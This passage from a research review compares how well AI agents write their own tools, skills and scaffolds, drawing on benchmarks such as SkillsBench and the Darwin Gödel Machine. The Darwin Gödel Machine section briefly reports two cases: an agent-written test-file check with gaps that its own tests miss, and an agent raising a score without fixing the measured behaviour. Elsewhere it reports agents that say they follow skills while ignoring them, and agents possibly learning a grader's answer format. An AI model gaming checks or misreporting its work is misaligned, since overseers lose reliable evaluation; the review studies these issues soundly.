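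Other models do better in the *Tool-Genesis* benchmark (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), though their tools are still far from reliable. The benchmark contains 86 working servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The servers contain 508 tools, and 9,441 tests check what the tools return. A model receives a description of what is needed in ordinary language, then has to decide which tools to provide, define their interfaces (their names and the inputs they accept) and write the code.

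Xia and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model wrote everything in one pass. In the second, it had up to ten steps to run its code, read the results and make repairs. The table gives the one-pass scores first, then the scores with repair.

| Model | Server runs | Interfaces match | Outputs match, including unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 → 0.941 | 0.688 → 0.867 | 0.161 → 0.246 |
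| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 → 0.977 | 0.116 → 0.912 | 0.037 → 0.255 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.372 → 0.976 | 0.342 → 0.898 | 0.087 → 0.235 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.000 → 0.326 | 0.000 → 0.285 | 0.000 → 0.058 |

Repair helps a great deal with getting a server to run and matching the expected interfaces. It also improves the outputs, but even the best score in the last column is about a quarter of the maximum. This would be expected if the model mainly repairs visible errors, since a crash produces an error message but a wrong number may look normal.

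The last column is also relevant to the doubt about the checksum function. GPT-5.1 with repair mostly produced interfaces that resembled the originals, but its tools still did badly on outputs, so mismatched formats probably don't explain all the failures of self-written tools.

These output scores are not percentages of correct answers, however. For an actual output $\hat{y}$ and an expected output $y^*$, Xia and colleagues calculate

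$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}S(\hat{y}, y^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}E(\hat{y}, y^*)$$

where $S$ measures whether the two outputs have the same fields and $E$ measures how similar their texts are according to an embedding model. If a tool returns a price of 90 when the right answer is 120, it can still score 1 on $S$. With a text similarity of 0.9, the wrong answer would receive 0.95 overall. The measure is therefore too lenient on exactly the kind of error that EvolveTool-Bench is designed to catch. It can also be too harsh on tools that retrieve live data. One of the published example servers searches Airbnb listings, and a correct search may not return the same listings as it did when Xia and colleagues collected the expected outputs.

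EvolveTool-Bench also gave the generated tools to a fixed agent running on Qwen3-14B. The agent scored 0.372 with the tools GPT-5.1 wrote in one pass and 0.604 with those it could repair. These scores are hard to interpret because the published formula gives zero on any task where the original tools achieve a perfect score.

### Starting from working code or known answers

Agents have produced much more reliable tools when they could build on code that already worked. ToolMaker, introduced in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), turns the code published with scientific papers into tools for tasks such as predicting the structure of a protein or extracting features from microscope images. The agent receives a short description of the task, the address of a code repository and one example call, but not the correct result of that call.

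ToolMaker first installs the repository and saves the working installation so that it can start each attempt from a clean copy. It then reads the code, makes a plan and writes a Python function. After running the function on the example, the model checks whether the result is plausible and looks for signs of an error. If it finds a problem, it investigates the cause, rewrites the function and tries again, with a summary of the earlier attempts in its context.

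Wölflein and colleagues tested each finished tool on two or three calls, using data the agent had not seen. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ToolMaker's tools passed every test in 12 of 15 cases. OpenHands, a general coding agent using the same model, produced only three tools that passed every test. ToolMaker cost an average of $0.94 per tool, compared with $0.15 for OpenHands.

One of ToolMaker's failures closely resembles the decoder problem. A tool for analysing proteins worked on two new sequences but failed on a third, which contained a special symbol for a hidden part of the sequence. The one example call used to build the tool had no such symbol. When the researchers added the symbol to that example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all three calls.

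The contrast with EvolveTool-Bench, where none of the 19 ToolMaker-style tools gave a correct answer, is less surprising given how the two evaluations differed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had to adapt the method to tasks that came without a repository, and they caution against treating the result as a verdict on the original. They describe the original's repair loop as relying on supplied tests, but Wölflein and colleagues withheld the tests while the agent was writing. The adapted version lacked the repository, which contained most of the difficult scientific code in the original. Wölflein and colleagues had also made sure by hand that every repository in their benchmark could be installed and used.

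ToolMaker also faced an easier standard. If test inputs were a random sample, a tool that worked on 80% of inputs would pass three calls with probability $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$, but 11 calls with probability less than 9%. Passing every test in the ToolMaker benchmark is good evidence that a tool isn't useless, but weaker evidence that it is safe on unusual data.

A later system of the same type worked on a larger and less selective collection of code. *ToolRosella* (2026) reports converting 61.5% of 122 scientific repositories into tools after repeated testing and repair. Agents using the resulting 1,580 tools succeeded on 84.0% of their tasks. The 84.0% figure covers only the converted repositories, and task success doesn't establish that each tool is correct.

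Agents can also check their tools against known answers. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the repeated steps of a company's written procedures into tools. They used the system to sort alarms in a fulfilment centre, a warehouse that packs and ships orders. Before deployment, an agent examines the data the tools will work with, writes candidate tools and repairs them using cases with known answers. The agent that handles the alarms then calls the finished tools, and writes new code only when it needs something they can't do.

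Kujanpää and colleagues build the tools in advance because production agents often lose time and reliability by writing new code for the same steps on every request. Testing against known answers is also stricter than ToolMaker's check, which had no correct result to compare with and so could pass a wrong but plausible number. A tool can still fail on a kind of alarm that none of the cases covers, just as the protein tool failed on a symbol missing from its example.

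## SkillsBench: instructions written by agents compared with instructions written by people

Unlike a program, a skill made up mostly of written instructions has no output to check, so researchers usually test one by comparing an agent's results with and without it. SkillsBench is a benchmark for this comparison. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the first version of *SkillsBench* in February, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) published a later one with newer models and a different procedure for having agents write their own skills. The two versions report different results for self-written skills, probably in part because the procedure changed.

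### Three conditions

The SKILL.md file in a skill package contains the skill's name, a one-line description and the instructions. The package may also include scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a session, the harness typically shows the model only the names and descriptions. The model opens a skill's full instructions if it decides that the skill applies.

Each SkillsBench task consists of an instruction, a working environment with data, and tests that decide whether the agent has passed. The agent attempts the task with no skills, with curated skills that the task's contributor supplied, or with skills that an agent wrote for itself. If $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ are the pass rates in these three conditions, the effects of the skills are

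$$\Delta_{\text{curated}} = r_B - r_A, \qquad \Delta_{\text{self}} = r_C - r_A$$

In one task, the agent has to use records of river flow to identify places at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses to estimate how often floods of a given size occur, and gave the function calls for fitting it. Agents with this skill passed 68.5% of the time. A skill may describe a method like this, but it must not contain the answer to a particular task. The task instruction never mentions which skill to use.

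Some of the curated skills in SkillsBench may contain text that a model wrote. The benchmark's rules require people to write the task instructions, but contributors could take skills from public repositories, and the checklist requires only that skills be correct and apply to similar tasks. SkillsBench therefore compares skills that people chose and reviewed with skills that nobody reviewed.

The choice of tasks also favours curated skills. Reviewers ran each candidate task with and without its skills, and rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference or that agents could solve without guidance. This makes sense for a benchmark about skills, but it means the average gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of work.

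### What the model could see when it wrote its skills

In the first version, the researchers ended each task with a request that the agent work out what knowledge the task required, write and save one to five skill documents, and then solve the task using them as reference. The agent did all of this in one session and had no earlier attempts to learn from, so the experiment tested whether a model benefits from writing down what it already knows.

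The later version used two sessions. In the first, a "creator" agent received the task instruction, access to the environment and one skill from Anthropic that explains how to write skills. The creator was instructed not to solve the task. In the second, a "solver" agent received the finished skills but none of the creator's reasoning. The creator could look at the task's data files, but it still had no record of successes and failures to work from.

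The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in every configuration where the researchers tested self-generated skills.

| Version | Agent and model | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 45.3 |
| First | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| First | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| First | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
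| First | Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| Later | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Later | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Later | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

In the first version, self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points, which is close to no effect. Curated skills raised it by 16.2 points across all seven configurations, including two that had no self-generated condition. Some self-generated skills were too vague to be useful, with advice such as "use pandas for data processing" (pandas is a Python library) without explaining how.

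In the later version, self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, whereas curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same configurations. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that newer models write harmful skills. In 10 of 12 reviewed runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the generated skills, so their content couldn't have made its work worse. If those runs are typical, most of the drop on these two configurations must have another cause, which the review doesn't identify. They may not be typical, because Li and colleagues chose them from tasks with extreme differences between conditions.

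With Claude Code, the two sessions shared a sandbox, and writing the skill could take up the whole run. In a task to convert a 3D model to another file format, the creator made a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended while the creator was still writing the skill. Claude Code passed this task in both of the other conditions. The comparison also used a higher effort setting for self-generated skills than for the baseline.

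The clearest success of a self-generated skill came in a task to stop a web page's layout from shifting. The creator listed the exact components at fault and the identifiers that the tests would check. Its skill gave the answers for that one page, so this was not a success for reuse either. The solver passed with it, but never passed on the same configuration with the curated skill, which gave general advice.

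Together, the two versions give good evidence that instructions a model writes before it starts a task are no substitute for reviewed ones. Neither version tests whether an agent that has already done the work can write a useful skill about it.

### Skills written after a successful run

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agent-written skills on 75 SkillsBench tasks. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, first tries each task without skills. If it produces a usable run, it turns that run into a skill and attempts the task five more times with the skill installed. A task that yields no skill scores zero in this condition.

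The agent scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with its own and 59.67% with the benchmark's curated skills. Codex and Claude Code, which also ran on GPT-5.5 here, gained less from their own skills (2.7 and 1.8 points). So skills written after a run helped, unlike those written in advance in SkillsBench, but they helped less than curated ones overall.

The agent produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47 it scored 85.24% with its own skills and 81.17% with the curated ones, which the paper presents as self-created skills surpassing human ones. The published averages also make it possible to work out the scores on the other 28 tasks. For curated skills, the average there is

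$$\frac{75 \times 59.67 - 47 \times 81.17}{28} \approx 23.6$$

and the same calculation gives almost exactly zero for the agent without skills.

| Tasks | No skills | Self-created skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 with a self-created skill | 74.9% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| 28 without one | 0.0% | 0.0% (by rule) | 23.6% |
| All 75 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

The agent's own skills made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve at least some of the time. The overall advantage of curated skills came entirely from tasks on which the agent scored zero by itself. This would be expected if an agent can only record its successes as skills, because it has no success to record when it lacks the necessary knowledge. A person can supply that knowledge.

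Even on the 47 tasks, the result may not carry over to new work, because the agent wrote each skill from one run of a task and then repeated the same task. Lin and colleagues found no stored answers in the skills, but some contained fixed file names, folder paths or number ranges from the original run. In one task, which involved controlling a simulated heating system, the agent's skill recorded a calibration routine that had worked once. The noise in the calibration data varied between runs, and the score fell from 80% to 20%.

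However, some of the skills helped another agent. Hermes, a separate agent running on the same model, scored 37.24% without skills, 48.02% with curated ones and 51.90% with those from MUSE-Autoskill. Skills written by Codex gave Hermes no improvement, although they covered the same number of tasks. Hermes used the transferred skills on the same tasks they came from, so these results are evidence that a different agent can follow the skills, but not that the skills work on different problems.

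### Tests before a skill enters the library

MUSE-Autoskill is designed to check new skills. If a skill package contains code and tests, the system runs the tests and adds the package only after they pass. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to repair the skill. For other packages, the system relies on weaker evidence, such as whether the code runs and whether the original task went well.

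This strict check applied to very few skills, because only 8% of the 50 packages contained tests and 90% consisted of a SKILL.md file alone. The gains in the previous section therefore can't be credited to testing. It is also unclear how much protection the tests would give, since the agent writes them itself. In the EvolveTool-Bench pilot, a decoder written by an agent passed half of its own tests but failed on every unseen input.

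A more direct check for written instructions is to have an agent use the skill on another case of the same task. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates skills this way. It has 100 cases across 20 tasks, 17 of which are adapted from SkillsBench. A model writes a skill from the task description and one example case, and a fixed agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses the skill on all the cases of that task. For instance, a skill for filling in court forms also has to work with details that differ from those in the example.

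The fixed agent scored 10.2% without skills and 74.5% with human-written ones. The gap is wide partly because Zhong and colleagues selected tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill. The table shows the scores when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the skills.

| How Haiku wrote the skill | Score | Share of generated skills the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| In one pass | 30.3% | 58.0% |
| Tried the task, reviewed its own run and revised | 26.5% | 51.3% |
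| Also asked a teacher who had the human-written skill | 34.0% | 49.3% |
| Followed a structured skill-writing procedure | 16.7% | 82.8% |

Skills that Haiku wrote in one pass helped here, unlike in SkillsBench. The selection of tasks is one likely reason, since a bad skill can barely lower the score of an agent that already fails nearly everything. Haiku did slightly worse after trying the task and reviewing its own run, though a difference of four points on 100 cases could be due to chance.

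More rounds of self-review did not help either. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated revision brought real improvement when feedback came from outside the loop, but that an agent revising on its own judgement drifted. The self-reviewing agent never learned whether its attempt was correct, so it could mistake a bad step for a good one and write it into the next version. Outside feedback still wasn't enough to match people. The best method across all the models tested closed only about 45% of the gap between performance with no skills and performance with human-written ones.

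Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran MUSE-Autoskill on this benchmark. The agent solved 43 of 100 cases without skills, 48 with its own and 72 with human-written ones.

### Keeping a library or just keeping the history

An agent can learn from a series of tasks by writing skills, or just by keeping the earlier tasks and their feedback in its context. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 100 tasks in each of five fields. The tasks run from easy to hard, in an order meant to let later tasks draw on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent receives feedback from the grading system and can create or revise skills.

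The table shows average rewards (from 0 to 1) for the two models and three fields that Guan and colleagues tested in every condition. In the first condition, the agent starts each task with no history or skills. In the second, it keeps its history and feedback but writes no skills.

| Model and field | Fresh start | History and feedback | With a skill library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
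| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.379 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
| Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.568 |

Experience raised the average by about 0.10, and maintaining a skill library added nothing more. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would have attributed the whole gain to skills.

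Much of the improvement came from healthcare, particularly from questions with short, fixed answers. On these, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without a library. A jump this large suggests that the agent may have been learning the answer format the grader accepts, which would help on the benchmark but has little to do with medicine.

The averages don't show some differences between kinds of task. Guan and colleagues report that skills helped more when a procedure recurred or the output had to follow a strict format, while keeping the full history often worked better for open-ended questions. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, built up more skills than the others but reused them less often, which suggests it was writing notes about single tasks.

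A library still has a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. A full history grows with every task and eventually exceeds the context limit, whereas an agent can open one skill at a time. An agent could also retrieve only parts of the history, but the *ContinualSkillBench* team said in a public discussion of the paper that retrieving earlier runs had done worse than keeping the plain history in preliminary tests.

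### Choosing from a large library

In SkillsBench, a person has already chosen the relevant skills for each task. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillBuffBench* that this makes the gain from curated skills an upper bound. In practice, an agent sees the descriptions of every installed skill and has to notice that one applies, choose it over similar ones and follow it. They therefore add a condition in which the agent chooses from an installed library, and compare it with giving the agent no skills and giving it the right skill.

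One study with a pool of 34,198 public skills suggests that the difference is large. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.4% with no skills and 55.4% when the researchers loaded curated skills for it. When it had to search a pool without those skills, it scored 38.4%, a gain of only 3 points instead of 20. These figures can't separate the effect of having to search from the effect of missing the best skills, but an organisation that installs a large public collection would face both.

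The quality of public skills is probably part of the problem. Li and colleagues rated skills from 0 to 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills averaged 6.2, while those in the benchmark averaged 10.1.

Adding more skills can make a good collection less useful. In the later version of SkillsBench, tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more. These are different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause. On 13 of the 87 tasks, curated skills lowered the pass rate, by up to 7.4 points. In several of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked, or displaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen. A skill that an agent writes for itself can do the same, and there may be no one to notice that it has no stated limits.

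### Whether a skill changed what the agent did

A log showing that an agent opened a skill doesn't prove that the skill made a difference, and neither does the agent's statement that it is following the skill. In the first version of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues observed that Codex frequently acknowledged the skills it had been given and then wrote its own solution. In the SkillLearnBench table above, the agent used 82.8% of the skills from the structured procedure, a much higher share than for any other method, but scored lowest with them.

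An agent may also follow a skill faithfully and do exactly what it would have done without it. To find the effect of a skill $s$ on a decision $a$ in task $x$, one has to compare how often the agent makes that decision with and without the skill:

$$P(a \mid x, s) - P(a \mid x, \text{no skill})$$

If an agent fits the right flood distribution in 70% of runs both with and without a skill, the skill has no measured effect on that choice, even if the agent cites it every time. A description in the context might also influence an agent that never mentions it. SkillsBench compares pass rates, which is a coarser form of the same test because a skill can change how an agent works without changing whether it passes.

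Stronger evidence comes from changing one detail of a skill and checking whether the agent's output changes with it. One SkillsBench task came close to this by accident. The agent had to calculate the mass of a 3D-printed part from a file that describes its shape. The self-generated skill gave the coordinates as millimetres and included a script with a conversion factor of 1,000, while the curated skill included instructions not to assume millimetres or convert the units. Both agents with the self-generated skill ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were off by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. It is therefore debatable whether the skill was wrong, but its conversion factor clearly determined the answer.

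## Live-SWE-agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that change their own scaffold

An agent can ignore a skill, but its scaffold affects every step it takes. Two systems from 2025 let an agent change that scaffold. Live-SWE-agent writes new tools while it works on a single software issue. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites an agent's code between rounds of testing and keeps an archive of the versions that still work.

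Researchers tested both mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. For each one, the agent receives the project's code and a description, such as a bug report, and has to change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests then check whether the issue is fixed and whether the rest of the project still works.

### Tools written for one issue

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started from mini-SWE-agent, a fixed scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model nothing but a command line. They left the control loop alone and changed only the text that the model sees. The agent handles an issue as follows:

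1. It reads the issue, along with instructions and examples on how to write a tool. The instructions mention that a tool doesn't have to be general.
2. It runs a command, such as a search through the project's files.
3. The scaffold returns the result with a short message asking the agent to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.
4. The agent either runs another command or writes a script, which it can then call and revise like any other program.
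5. The loop continues until the agent submits its change to the code.

One script the agent wrote was an editing tool that prints a warning if the text to be replaced isn't in the file. The standard command `sed` reports success even then, so an agent may believe it has made a change when it hasn't. For an issue in library catalogue software, the agent wrote a program that displays MARC files, a format for publication records, in readable form. A developer of a general coding scaffold would be unlikely to think of including such a program. The agent could not have known it needed one before looking into the issue, which is why Xia and colleagues let it write tools throughout the task.

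The scaffold doesn't carry the tools over to the next issue, so a faulty script, unlike a faulty program in Voyager's library, can affect only the issue it was written for.

The reminder after each command seems important. On a sample of 50 issues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool-making, 64% with only the initial instructions and 76% with the reminder as well. It wrote 2.92 tools per issue without the reminder and 3.28 with it, so the improvement probably didn't come from writing more tools.

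### An archive of agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the other system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for an agent built on a language model, so the DGM tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead.

The first agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the DGM repeated these steps:

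1. The search program picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives this description as a coding task, with its own code as the project to change.
4. The resulting agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
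5. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, including those that score lower than their parents.

Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. The others had damaged themselves too badly to continue.

If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

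An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This gives low-scoring agents a chance to produce better descendants, and the best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues always picked the highest scorer as the parent, the best result on SWE-bench fell from 50.0% to 39.7%. Without an archive, the best result was 23.0%.

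The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't change the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. Later systems such as Hyperagents also let agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

Many of the successful edits were ones a programmer might have suggested. One let the editor show a range of lines instead of a whole file. Another added a `str_replace` command, which replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once. A third added a check on the agent's finished work. If the agent has changed nothing, or only test files, the scaffold restores the original code and lets it try again, up to three attempts in total.

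However, the check as first written recognizes a test file only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. A file such as `package/tests/test_parser.py` matches none of these patterns, so the check would accept a change to that file alone. The agent also wrote tests for the check, but they all pass because every test file they use has a path starting with `tests/`. In a separate experiment with a different target, an agent raised its score on a check without fixing the behaviour the check was supposed to measure.

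### Scores and costs

The table compares both systems with fixed scaffolds that people wrote, using the same model in each row.

| System | Model | Tasks | Fixed scaffold | Self-changed scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified (500) | mini-SWE-agent, 59.8% | 63.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified (500) | mini-SWE-agent, 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (500) | mini-SWE-agent, 70.6% | 75.4% |
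| Live-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified (500) | mini-SWE-agent, 74.2% | 77.4% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-Bench Pro (731) | SWE-agent, 43.6% | 45.8% |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (200) | OpenHands, 51.0% | 50.0% |

Each of Live-SWE-agent's gains is small enough that chance could explain it, but all five go in the same direction. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, tool-making raised the average cost per issue from $0.56 to $0.68. Over 500 issues, that is $60 more for 24 more solutions, or $2.50 for each additional solution. With GPT-5, the average cost fell by a cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with several programming languages, Live-SWE-agent started with only a command line and did at least as well as SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with editing and viewing tools written by people.

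The DGM raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0%, but it started from a deliberately basic agent. With the same model on the same tasks, OpenHands scored one percentage point higher than the DGM's best agent. The DGM took about two weeks and $22,000 to produce that agent, though Zhang and colleagues point out that people also spent a lot of time developing OpenHands. Live-SWE-agent adds 12 cents per issue, so its extra cost would reach $22,000 after about 183,000 issues.

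The 50.0% is probably a little too high as well, because the search picked its best agent using the same tasks that produced the score. Results on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark with several programming languages, suggest the size of this effect. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so even the lower figure is more than double the starting score. The best agent from the SWE-bench search also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that search had not used, so its edits helped on other tasks too.

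Xia and colleagues also compared the two systems on 60 issues, where Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0% and the DGM 53.3%. They took the DGM's score from earlier work instead of rerunning the system, so this is weaker evidence than the comparisons in the table.

### Which models benefit

Tool-making can lower a weak model's score. On the sample of 50 issues, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 mini fell from 60% to 58%, while GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 62% to 76%. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more.

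The full benchmark supports this less clearly. There GPT-5 mini gained 3.2 points instead of losing two, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 4.8 instead of 14. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score without tool-making but gained no more than GPT-5 mini. A stronger model has fewer unsolved issues left, so it may be fairer to ask what share of the remaining failures disappeared:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{100 - \text{old score}}$$

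This comes to 8% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for GPT-5, 16% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model evidently needs a certain level of ability before it can make useful tools. It is uncertain whether the benefit keeps growing above that level.

The DGM's edits helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, much more on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, its score rose from 19.0% with the first agent to 59.5% with the best one. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini, the best agent's edits added only 1.2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those edits may have compensated for weaknesses that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

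*CHART* (2026) found a similar pattern. It applied the same automated scaffold search to three versions of a model with different amounts of training, and the least-trained version ended up with the worst scaffolds.

### The flaws in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the issue never mentioned. The overall rate is probably lower because OpenAI chose difficult tasks for the audit, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

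The other problem was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Four of OpenAI's example tasks are among the 200 in the DGM experiment, although that experiment used an older model that OpenAI didn't test.

These flaws make absolute scores such as Live-SWE-agent's 77.4% unreliable as a measure of programming ability. They affect comparisons of two scaffolds on the same model less, because both scaffolds face the same faulty tests and the model has memorized the same answers. They may still make the scaffolds look more alike than they are, because faulty tests reject some of the better scaffold's correct solutions and a model that has memorized a fix has less need for good tools.

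The DGM used the tests both to direct its search and to measure the result. Where a test was wrong, o1 may have been diagnosing a failure that the agent didn't cause.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The original paper has no SWE-Bench Pro score for the DGM, and Live-SWE-agent's advantage on that benchmark is 2.2 points, or about 16 issues.

### The case for a fixed scaffold, and against it

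A fixed scaffold makes an agent easier to test and repair. Developers can repeat a run under the same conditions, apart from the model's randomness. They can review each change before releasing it, and everyone investigating a failure looks at the same version. By contrast, at about three tools per issue, Live-SWE-agent would write some 1,600 unreviewed scripts over 500 issues. If one caused a failure, an investigator would have to recover the script from the trajectory.

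The DGM gives up less of this. Once the search ends, its best agent is a fixed scaffold, and people can read its edits before using it. *StarHarness* (2026), which adapts scaffolds to business software, likewise says that developers can test and reverse its edits like any other change to code.

Fixed scaffolds also fail in recognizable ways. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found that each scaffold had its own typical failures with both models. OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands was prone to verification failures and to running out of turns. A developer who knows this can look for the cause in the scaffold first. Developers would find it harder to learn the typical failures of a scaffold that is different on every task.

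Developers can still change a fixed scaffold. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, which evaluates models independently, significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. Scores from before and after the upgrade therefore reflect different scaffolds as well as different models.

The main argument against fixed scaffolds is that they contain developers' guesses about what a model needs, and a guess that suited one model may hold back the next. These guesses vary widely. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Aider gives its model no tools and SWE-agent gives its model 35. The user directs the work in Aider, while the model does in OpenHands. Zhang and colleagues observe that recent models have allowed scaffolds for coding benchmarks to become simpler, but they still expect harder tasks to require components that a model can't replace, such as external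 memory.

This argument supports simple scaffolds at least as much as self-changing ones. Mini-SWE-agent scored 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, and adding tool-making raised the score by 3.2 points.

### The same model in different scaffolds

If the guesses built into a fixed scaffold often held models back, changing the scaffold should change a model's score a lot. Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting estimates of how much it does.

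*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports one of the largest controlled tests, with three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. One scaffold was mini-SWE-agent, and the other two had additional tools for reading, searching and editing. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation between scaffolds was at most about

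$$\sqrt{0.003 \times 0.25} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. Averages can hide a bad match, however. The model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

Public leaderboards give a very different impression. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with more than one scaffold. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model in the same scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small updates don't explain the whole gap. But the entries come from different teams, which put different amounts of work into them and may have tuned a scaffold for one model.

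Small experiments can't settle the matter. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267 on simulated customer service tasks. With only 15 tasks, that is a difference of four tasks, and the noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three general-purpose scaffolds that all work reasonably well, whereas a leaderboard includes both weak scaffolds and ones that teams have refined for that benchmark. If so, a poor scaffold can greatly lower a model's score, but replacing one decent scaffold with another usually changes it little.

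### Automated scaffold search

A simpler approach than the DGM's self-improvement is to have one agent improve another's scaffold. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code write scaffolds for other agents. In each round, Claude Code can open the code, scores and complete trajectories of every earlier scaffold, work out what went wrong and write new candidates. The search program tests these and saves the results for the next round. A typical search covers about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

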